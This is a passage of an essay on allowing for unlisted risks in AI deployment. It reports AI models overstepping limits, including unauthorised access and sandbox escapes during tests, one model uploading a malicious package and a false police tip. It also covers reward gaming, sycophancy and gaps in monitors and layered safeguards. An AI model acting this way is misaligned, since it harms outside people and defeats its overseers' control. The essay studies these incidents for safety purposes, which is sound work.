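Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2022), in *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis*, object that a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) cannot include failure modes that nobody has discovered. Their example is a reactor at the South Texas Project, which shut down automatically from full power on 18 December 1995 after an electrical fault. All 57 control rods should have dropped fully into the core to stop the reaction, but three stopped just under three inches short.

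The rods had passed the usual drop test when the plant refuelled. Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design became prone to buckling after exposure to radiation, and they had to develop new equations to explain how this slowed the rods. The reactor stayed safely shut down because the rods had more stopping power than necessary.

Wortman and colleagues state the objection mathematically. Any probability engineers calculate today depends on the information they have today. That information does not describe the moment when an undiscovered fault first appears, so engineers cannot calculate a probability for it. Engineers who calculate a total anyway are assuming, usually without saying so, that people have already found every fault that matters.

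This is a good objection to treating a PRA's result as the whole risk, but it is less convincing as an objection to every estimate of unknown risk. Nobody could have described the buckling in advance, but someone could have used the NRC's database of incidents to count how often new kinds of fault had appeared in reactors in earlier years. The Good-Turing estimate also relies on past records, though it does not show how bad the next surprise will be.

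The margin at South Texas worked because the unknown fault affected something that already had spare capacity. Spare cash would also protect the furniture maker against an unknown cause of overpayment, but not against an unknown way for the purchasing agent to leak the company's designs.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers a way to correct a risk estimate without listing what it has missed. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, but the chance that the argument has a hidden flaw is probably much larger.

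Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Applying this to both terms gives:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

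The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Someone also has to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is. The flaw could be an overlooked scenario, a wrong theory or an arithmetic error.

Suppose an AI company puts the chance of a disaster from a new model at 1 in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and a disaster happens anyway is 0.000001 × 0.999, or about 1 in a million. The chance that the argument is flawed and a disaster happens is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the company's estimate. If the company had promised to keep the risk to 1 in 100,000 or less, the corrected estimate would exceed that limit, even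 though the original was well within it.

Changing the inputs shows which of them matter:

| Stated risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Corrected risk, per million | Multiple of the stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 101 | 101 |
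| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,009 | 1.01 |

The stated risk is a thousand times lower in the second row than in the first, but the corrected risk is almost the same. Once a stated risk is very low, further work on the known scenarios barely reduces the corrected risk, and the company should spend its time checking the argument or reducing the harm if the argument fails. The correction makes little difference in the last row because the stated risk is already high.

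Some stated risks are far lower than any of these. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. When a stated risk is that low, practically all the actual risk comes from the chance that the estimate is wrong.

#### Estimating the two extra numbers

Retractions and errors in published papers give some evidence of how often careful arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Another study found errors, mostly from rounding and copying, in roughly 11 per cent of a sample of statistical results from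 *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. An AI company's argument about a model that is a few weeks old has usually had less scrutiny than a published paper, so 1 in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the argument is flawed.

Long arguments are especially vulnerable to mistakes. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven put one risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the stated risk.

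Reviewers can estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully by asking separately about the theory, the model and the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model failed. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy. They made this mistake even though they understood the theory and knew that the stakes were high.

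The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, because the flaw could be anything. A flaw doesn't necessarily mean the risk is higher. Critics found a gap in the Brookhaven argument after the collider had been running for five years, and their estimate of the risk went down when they corrected it.

Ord and colleagues therefore also use the formula backwards, to find what someone would have to believe for a risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of the collider destroying the Earth if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody should assume such a low figure without a substantial argument for it. An AI company could publish the same kind of calculation, and critics could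 then question the probability it requires.

#### Does more uncertainty always mean more risk?

When an argument puts a risk at 1 in a billion, doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that doubt could in principle lower the estimate as well as raise it.

A company can reduce the correction by making a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the first row of the table, the corrected risk would fall from 11 in a million to about 1 in a million. But two arguments that start from the same list of scenarios will both fail if the list is missing something important, so the team making the second argument would need to make its own list.

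### Four ways to make an allowance

The formula suits a single argument about a severe risk. For everyday decisions the furniture maker has simpler choices.

| Allowance | Example for the purchasing agent | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "other" entry in the risk list | Add €30,000 to a listed yearly loss of €70,000 | There is a record of past surprises | People who guess the figure tend to make it too small |
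| A safety margin | Accept a listed loss of up to €50,000, though the company could bear €100,000 | The decision depends on a threshold | The size is hard to justify |
| A reserve | Keep €40,000 for losses that have no listed cause | Money or time can repair the harm | It cannot undo a death or a leaked secret |
| A leftover category in the tool's output | Send any order that fits no rule to the manager | Cases arrive one at a time | It misses a strange case that looks familiar |

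#### An "other" entry

The fault tree experiments are a warning against filling in this entry by instinct. It is better to use records. Suppose the furniture maker's agent caused €400,000 of losses over several years, and €120,000 of that came from causes that were not on the risk list at the time. Unlisted causes then account for 30 per cent of losses, so the listed ones should be 70 per cent of next year's total:

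total = listed loss / (1 − unlisted share) = €70,000 / 0.7 = €100,000

The "other" entry should be €30,000. Adding 30 per cent to the listed loss, an easy mistake, would give only €21,000.

Judging by the two teams' searches, 4 hazards in 40, or 10 per cent, were missing. This is a share of hazards while the 30 per cent is a share of money, so both figures can be right if the overlooked hazards tend to be expensive, perhaps because nobody had prepared for them.

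#### A safety margin

A margin lets a company allow for missing risks without claiming to know their size. The EU's Code of Practice requires one for each identified systemic risk. But a margin usually has to cover other things too, such as errors in the estimates of listed risks. If a company keeps its assessed risk at a fifth of its limit, and the listed risks are actually twice as large as estimated, the margin left for everything else falls from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2.5. The company should therefore decide and record how much of the margin is for missing risks. Otherwise the people who estimate the risks and the people who set the limit may each assume that the others have allowed for missing risks.

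#### A reserve

Project managers commonly keep two reserves. The contingency reserve pays for risks on the project's list, and the project manager can usually spend it. The management reserve pays for work nobody foresaw, and the manager needs approval from someone more senior to spend it. Keeping the reserves separate prevents listed risks from using up the money for unlisted ones.

Insurers have a similar problem with their computer models of catastrophes, which leave out some dangers. The 2011 floods in Thailand cost insurers more than $10 billion, and few of them had a model for such floods. In 2014 the Association of British Insurers published a guide to these "non-modelled" risks. An insurer can add a percentage to the model's result, hold more capital or sell less cover in places the model describes badly.

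An AI company could keep time in reserve as well as money. In the first version of its safety framework, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause development of larger models. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic had dropped this promise by March 2025. A company that can wait three months can respond to a danger it never listed, which is much harder if it has already promised investors a release date.

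#### A leftover category

Some tools sort cases into categories, and they can show when a case fits none of them well. Lawson (2024), in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, describes this feature for a system that forecasts winter ozone pollution in Utah. The system applies rules such as "if the wind is calm and the snow is deep, ozone will be elevated". Each rule gives its outcome a score from 0 to 1 for how possible it is. These scores are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. The system then calculates:

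unsure = 1 − the highest score

If the best-supported outcome scores 0.6, "unsure" scores 0.4. A developer could instead divide every outcome's score by 0.6, so that the best-supported outcome scores 1 and "unsure" disappears. Lawson objects that this implies the system covers every possible outcome.

Designers of many AI safety tools have the same choice. A program that sorts chatbot conversations into ten kinds of harm can force each one into the nearest category, or it can report that 6 per cent fitted none of them. A person should read those conversations first. But an "unsure" category records only cases that fit the other categories poorly. If the purchasing agent overpays a copy of itself by 2 per cent, the order looks normal, so the "unsure" figure stays close to zero.

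### Should companies publish a number for unknown risks?

Collman and colleagues think AI companies should publish estimates of the risk from every source, "including unknown unknowns". They also want each company to state how reliable its protections are, how often its tests will miss a danger or raise a false alarm, how much remaining risk it accepts, and how it arrived at these figures. They expect people to attack the numbers and see this as an advantage. If publication is impossible, they would accept closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the power to stop the work.

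The opposing view is that such numbers have no basis. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, treat ignorance as different in kind from incomplete knowledge. When people do not know what could happen or how, they cannot meaningfully give a probability or even a plausible range. Readers might mistake an invented figure such as "0.3 per cent" for a measurement. The company also has an interest in choosing a low figure.

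Writers on nuclear safety have suggested relying less on probabilities. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Fukushima, risk, and probability* (2011) notes that the estimated chance of a tsunami seriously damaging the Fukushima plant was extremely small. It recommends also thinking about the worst that could happen, an approach the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic". This is a useful check on a low estimate, but almost any activity could conceivably end in disaster, so a company cannot use worst cases alone to decide which risks to spend money on.

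Physicists have made some progress in quantifying unknown sources of error. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) compares two methods that use several independent measurements of the same quantity. If the measurements disagree by more than their stated errors allow, at least one must have an unknown fault, and the size of the disagreement is evidence of how large such faults are. One method assumes that a faulty measurement is worthless, while the other assumes that every measurement may be somewhat biased and overconfident. In three case studies, both methods typically doubled the ordinary uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme results by many orders of magnitude. Their results usually differed by about a factor of ten.

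A factor of ten is a large disagreement, but it is much smaller than the correction. An AI company could try something similar by asking five teams to estimate the same risk separately. Wide disagreement would be a good reason to distrust the average, but close agreement would be a weaker reason to trust it, because the teams may all overlook the same things.

The sceptics are right to distrust precise figures. Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors bands that each cover a factor of ten or so, which is about as much precision as anyone can defend for a new kind of AI risk. But a company that decides to release a model has made a judgement about its unknown risks, even if it publishes no number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when someone has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. For example, a company that accepts a total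 risk of 1 in 10,000 and has listed risks of 1 in 20,000 can release its model only if it believes that the unlisted risks are also below 1 in 20,000.

The company would probably do best to publish that implied limit, with its reasons for believing it. It would not then have to claim that it knows the size of the unknown risk. It should also publish figures that outsiders can check, such as the share of last year's incidents that were not on its list. If the list missed half of the minor incidents, the company will struggle to argue that it missed almost none of the severe ones. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest testing a method for estimating disasters on smaller and more common accidents.

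An allowance for unknown disasters affects a choice only when there is some reason to think that one option exposes people to more unknown danger than the other. There is reason to think this about releasing a model with new abilities. Some people worry that any such allowance would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not somehow destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

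### "Something else" as a hypothesis

The dispute reflects an old problem in the philosophy of science. A list of explanations can always end with "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. Including it makes the list complete, so the probabilities can add up to 1. But Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, requires knowing how likely that evidence would be under each explanation, and "something else" does not predict anything in particular.

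Suppose the furniture maker is paying too much for timber. It gives a 60 per cent chance that the supplier is short of stock, 30 per cent that the agent has misread the units and 10 per cent to something else. It then learns that it overpays only sellers who use AI agents. The chance of seeing this pattern might be, say, 2 per cent if the supplier is short of stock and 1 per cent if the agent has misread the units. The company also needs a figure for "something else", but that description gives it no basis for choosing one. A figure of 1 per cent would lower the probability of "something else" to about 6 per cent, while a figure of 50 per cent would raise it to about 77 per cent.

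The company should treat evidence that fits none of its explanations as a reason to search for new ones. It does not need an exact probability to do this.

When someone thinks of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones need to be revised. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this called reverse Bayesianism. The old possibilities become less likely to make room for the new one, but their probabilities stay in the same proportions to each other. If a company thought fraud was twice as likely as a mistake, then under this rule it should still think so after discovering a third explanation.

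Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that a discovery can change those proportions. For example, the furniture maker might think three suppliers are probably conspiring because they quote exactly the same price. Then someone points out a possibility the company had not considered, that honest suppliers might all use the same AI model to set their prices. This makes honest behaviour more likely relative to conspiracy, but the rule would have left the proportion unchanged.

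Their objection matters for anyone who maintains a risk list. When a team adds a new risk, it should reassess related entries rather than shrink every entry equally to make room. It should also reconsider the "other" entry, which may need to grow, even though a risk has just moved out of it, if the team found that risk only because of an accident. Such a discovery is evidence that the team's searches miss things.

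### Two decisions about the purchasing agent

The furniture maker is considering whether to raise the limit on orders the agent can place by itself from €10,000 to €50,000. The change would save €30,000 a year in managers' time. The company expects it to add €24,000 a year in losses from listed risks, which appears to leave a gain of €6,000. But if unlisted causes account for 30 per cent of all losses, as they have in the past, the expected added loss is €24,000 / 0.7, or about €34,000. The company would then lose about €4,000 a year from the change, so it should keep the present limit.

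This result depends heavily on the allowance for unlisted causes. The change is worthwhile if they account for less than 20 per cent of losses. Suppose €80,000 of the €120,000 in past surprises came from a single incident. Without that incident, the unlisted share would be 12.5 per cent and the change would be worthwhile. However, the records come from a period when the agent could not place large orders, and a higher limit may attract new kinds of fraud. The company could try a limit of €20,000 for six months and record how much of any loss comes from causes it had not listed.

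The company also considers letting the agent choose between delivery dates for orders that a manager has already approved. This would save €12,000 a year, with €1,200 in expected losses from listed risks. The same allowance for unlisted causes raises the expected loss to about €1,700, and if half of all losses came from unlisted causes it would be €2,400. The company would lose money only if unlisted causes accounted for more than 90 per cent of losses, so it can go ahead without agreeing on their exact share.

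## How to limit and learn from harms that were never listed

The furniture maker's €10,000 limit caps the loss from any single order its purchasing agent places, whether the supplier lied, the agent misread the units, or something went wrong that nobody at the company had imagined. Safeguards like this work without anyone naming the hazard, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold for an unlisted harm.

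### Limits on what a system can reach

An AI system can do damage only through the money, accounts, networks and machines it can reach. Developers therefore often test a new model in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. A sound sandbox stops even attacks that the testers never thought of.

A sandbox limits harm only if the testers are right that it is sealed. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely been relying on the configuration alone.

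Even a correctly configured sandbox can have an unknown flaw. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used such a flaw to escape during an evaluation. Testers also sometimes leave a way out open on purpose, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it tested Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The Institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

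Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape its sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

A limit that lists permitted actions blocks everything else by default, whereas a list of forbidden actions, like any list of risks, omits what nobody anticipated. If the furniture maker lets the agent pay only the 40 suppliers in its database, the agent can't pay a stranger under any pretext, even one nobody has heard of, but a person has to approve each new supplier. The company also needs a limit on total spending, or the agent could still place four orders of €8,000 instead of one for €32,000.

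### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a few users, watches what happens, and widens access in steps, so that an unexpected fault harms hundreds of people instead of millions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both released models first to select partners and slowed some releases.

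A limited trial works if the harm shows up early and among few users. If none of 1,000 users comes to serious harm, that is good evidence that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. But at that rate, 3,000 people in a million would still be harmed. A slow harm, such as pupils losing the habit of working alone, may not show up until the trial is over. The trial users may also be unrepresentative. Select partners are mostly companies with expert staff, so the trial is unlikely to include a lonely user who talks to a chatbot all day.

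Some harms barely exist at a small scale. If 1 per cent of businesses use the purchasing agent, it will meet a copy of itself in about 1 per cent of its negotiations, but if half of them use it, this will happen in about half. Trial customers could therefore report excellent prices even if the full release would raise prices across an industry. The agent's supplier could partly correct for this by setting up a trial market where most of the traders are copies of the agent.

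A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, gives up this safeguard because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them.

### Monitoring for anything unusual

Many monitors look for a named fault, such as a request for a bomb recipe. A general monitor tracks quantities that many harms would affect, like total spending, complaints, hours of use per person or attempts to reach unfamiliar systems. The furniture maker could compare what it pays for timber each month with a published price index, and it would notice a growing gap even without a theory about the cause.

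After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a monitor of this sort for its test environments. When a model aggressively probes its surroundings or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, regardless of what the model was trying to achieve.

A monitor is useful only if the harm affects something it records, it is running in the right place, and somebody acts on the alarm. Each condition can fail. A price 2 per cent too high may go unnoticed amid ordinary price variation. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's latest risk report, highlights a gap in the company's classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous content) that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic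 also found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

A regular drill would shorten such gaps. Once a week, the furniture maker could send the monitor a harmless fake order from an invented supplier. If no alarm sounds, the company learns within days that the monitor is broken.

### Rolling back and shutting down

A developer can switch a product off or return to an older version without understanding the fault. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic resumed training from a copy saved before this behavior began.

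Going back to an earlier version works only if a copy of that version exists and doesn't have the fault. If the purchasing agent has bargained badly with copies of itself since its first version, going back one version would not fix the problem.

Someone also has to be able to act in time. Nobody at the furniture maker can stop the agent between midnight and seven. If a fault at 12:30 a.m. made it place an €8,000 order every ten minutes, it would have ordered €312,000 worth of goods by seven. A company that has dismissed its buyers may find that it can't switch the agent off without halting production. Such a company should rehearse by running without the agent for a day every few months.

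Shutting down the agent also can't undo some harms. The company can cancel an order, but it can't recall a confidential price list that the agent has emailed to a competitor. For actions that can't be undone, the company needs a safeguard that works beforehand, such as a person who approves every attachment.

### Layers of protection, and what they share

Because each of these safeguards can fail, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends using several at once, as nuclear engineers do. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently.

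Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful actions. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent. If they all miss the same 10 per cent, the second and third layers add nothing, and 10 per cent gets through.

Most real systems are somewhere in between. Let s be the share of harmful actions that all three layers miss because of a common weakness, and assume that they fail independently on the rest. Each layer still misses 10 per cent overall, so the share that gets through is:

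s + (1 − s) × ((0.1 − s) / (1 − s))³

| Share missed because of a common weakness | Share that gets past all three layers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 10% |

If the three layers share a weakness that affects only 1 harmful action in 100, they let through about eleven times as many harmful actions as they would if they failed independently. If the weakness affects more actions than that, it accounts for nearly everything that gets through, so adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help.

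In January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. Ee and colleagues recount that the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, so only a low-voltage switch prevented a detonation. A designer who had multiplied four small failure rates would have badly underestimated the danger, because one accident disabled three of the mechanisms.

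Anthropic found a subtler weakness shared by two safeguards when it investigated its four incidents. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to reach a security company's database. It had repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested whether a new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have caught this. The monitor would have missed it because it accepted the same mistaken argument, so in this case it would not have been an independent check on the model's own judgement.

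Anthropic studied three incidents in depth. The classifiers it ships with another of its models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, but the testers had deliberately run the models without such protections, as is usual in cybersecurity tests.

A team can look for common weaknesses by asking, for each pair of layers, what single event or false belief would defeat both. Suppose the furniture maker has a second copy of the agent's model check every order, and a manager approves large orders based on the agent's summary. The copy may accept a bad price for the same reason the agent did, and the manager sees only what the agent has written. A price index that the agent can't influence would be a more independent check than either.

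### When the model is not capable enough to do the harm

A bank doesn't need to list all the frauds that a toddler might attempt, because a toddler can't carry out any of them. Developers sometimes make a similar argument about an AI model:

1. Every path to a certain kind of catastrophe requires the model to have a particular ability, such as carrying out a long plan without anyone noticing.
2. Tests show that the model lacks this ability.
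3. So the model can't cause that kind of catastrophe by any path, including the paths that nobody has imagined.

This argument is attractive to anyone worried about unlisted risks because it can rule out whole groups of scenarios at once. Anthropic starts the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report with a claim of this type, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

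In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

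The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

#### Paths that need no special ability

The first step of the argument itself depends on a list of known paths to harm, because it has to show that every path requires the ability in question. A path that nobody has thought of might not require it. For example, thousands of agents that bargain slightly badly can raise prices across an industry without any covert planning. A person can also supply what the model lacks, such as a specialist document that it never saw in training. The argument is therefore stronger for harm from a model that deliberately works against people than for accidents or human misuse.

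#### Why the argument weakens as models improve

Testers can rarely be sure that a model lacks an ability, especially when it passes the hardest tests available. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on general trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) was reporting that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

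The gap between what a model can do and what would be dangerous is a safety margin that shrinks with every new model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A margin that would have lasted 12 months at the old rate would last about 6 months at double the rate and 4 at triple. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

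A company may not notice when its safety margin has gone. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead.

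An argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities should therefore have an expiry date. The company should name those abilities, say how soon it will test for them again, and state which safeguards it will rely on once the argument fails. Building those safeguards takes time, so the company has to start while the argument still holds.

### From a surprise to a new entry on the list

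When something unexpected happens anyway, the people involved need a procedure they can follow whatever the event is. NIST also recommends this in Manage 2.3, and such an event may trigger a review under the EU's Code of Practice. Suppose an accountant at the furniture maker notices that timber has cost 3 per cent more than the price index for three months in a row.

1. **Detect.** The accountant reports the difference on a short form that anyone can use. The form asks what happened and why it seemed odd, but doesn't ask the accountant to choose a type of fault.
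2. **Recognise that no category fits.** The person who sorts the reports compares this one with fake invoices, wrong goods and leaked prices, and marks it "none of these". A second person checks the sorting, since a hurried reader might file it under the nearest heading.
3. **Assign an owner.** Within two working days, a named manager takes responsibility. Without an owner, the purchasing team may assume that the software supplier is investigating, and the supplier may never hear about it.
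4. **Act provisionally.** The owner has a person approve all timber orders for a month while the company looks for the cause. Anthropic took a provisional step of this sort in 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them.
5. **Add the risk to the tool.** Once testers have traced the problem to bargaining between copies of one model, the company writes a scenario, a test and a threshold for action. The test should include variations, such as a seller with a different model from the same developer.
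6. **Re-measure coverage.** The company compares the revised tool with its reference list. If the reference list lacks the risk too, the company tells the people who maintain it. It also searches old records for earlier cases.
7. **Tell users.** Anyone who relied on an earlier clean result needs to know what that result did not show. The company adds the change to its coverage statement, with the date.

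Searching old records can be a large job. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August it discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. This review found no other case as serious.

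The provisional step is the easiest to skip, because acting before anyone knows the cause feels premature. A short deadline helps, because the owner can justify a month of extra approvals much more easily than a permanent rule when the evidence is weak.

#### A running measure

A company can measure how well its list fits events by recording the share of incidents that match no existing category. If the agent's supplier receives 60 incident reports in a quarter and 9 match no category, the share is 15 per cent. The supplier has to use the categories that existed when the quarter began, because otherwise it could create a category for each surprise and always report zero.

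With so few incidents, the true rate behind 9 cases out of 60 could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 26 per cent, so a fall to 10 per cent the next quarter would be weak evidence that the true rate had fallen. The share can also fall because, for example, staff force unusual incidents into existing categories, and it can rise because the company has become better at noticing problems. The supplier should publish the number of incidents alongside the share, and count severe incidents separately.

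### Two cases from the companies' own reports

#### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI's staff knew about the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but nobody had tested for it or decided to exclude it. By OpenAI's account, the update finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a return to the previous version, which took about a day. The change to the instructions is a good example of provisional action, since OpenAI made it before working out the cause.

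OpenAI later suspected that a combination of changes had caused the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked helpful by itself, and testing them separately could miss a fault that appeared only when they were combined.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, which addresses this fault. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the other results looked good. This broader promise is more valuable for unlisted risks, because it lets a tester's unease about a fault nobody has named yet count against a release.

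People noticed the flattery quickly, largely because it was an obvious failure and ChatGPT has a huge number of users. A milder version, or one that affected only people in distress, could have gone on much longer.

#### A false tip to the police

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form it should not have. It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the practical effects minimal.

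Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and that the police heard about it nine days after that, on 7 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

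The risk is harder to classify than sycophancy. Anthropic had written about models that act recklessly to finish a task, so it knew of the general hazard. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it had considered false police tips and decided to accept the risk. This is best described as a known hazard with an overlooked scenario, and a "what if" session about random web pages might well have found that scenario.

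Anthropic's main change was to cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This also prevents unlisted harms on real websites, which another instruction would not have done. But the evaluations become somewhat less realistic, because Claude may behave differently on copies of websites than on the real ones.

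Anthropic did add tests for the earlier cybersecurity incidents. It wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them", and that it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since built one. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. This is an improvement, though all the tests took place in simulations.

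### What incident databases leave out

Other companies can learn from these two cases because OpenAI and Anthropic published them. Many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so the police tip would probably have gone unnoticed in a spam folder if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

Companies that search hard for incidents and publish them can also look worse than companies that do neither. A buyer who compares suppliers by their number of recorded incidents would reward those that don't report. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Pilots in the United States can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and in return they get some protection from penalties. A similar arrangement for AI companies might lead to more reports of near misses, which rarely make the news because nobody got hurt.

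The databases also over-represent faults that attract publicity. If a team decides which risks to test for by counting entries, it will spend its time on the faults that journalists find interesting.

Even an accurate incident database records only harms that have already happened, so it has no entries for an AI-assisted pandemic or any other catastrophe that models have only recently become able to cause. Teams should use incident records to add risks to a tool, but never to remove a severe risk just because it has no entries.

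### If the first accident is a catastrophe

The procedure for learning from surprises works only if people survive the first one and can still respond. That is a safe assumption for a misread order or a flattering chatbot, but it may be false for the worst risks from AI.

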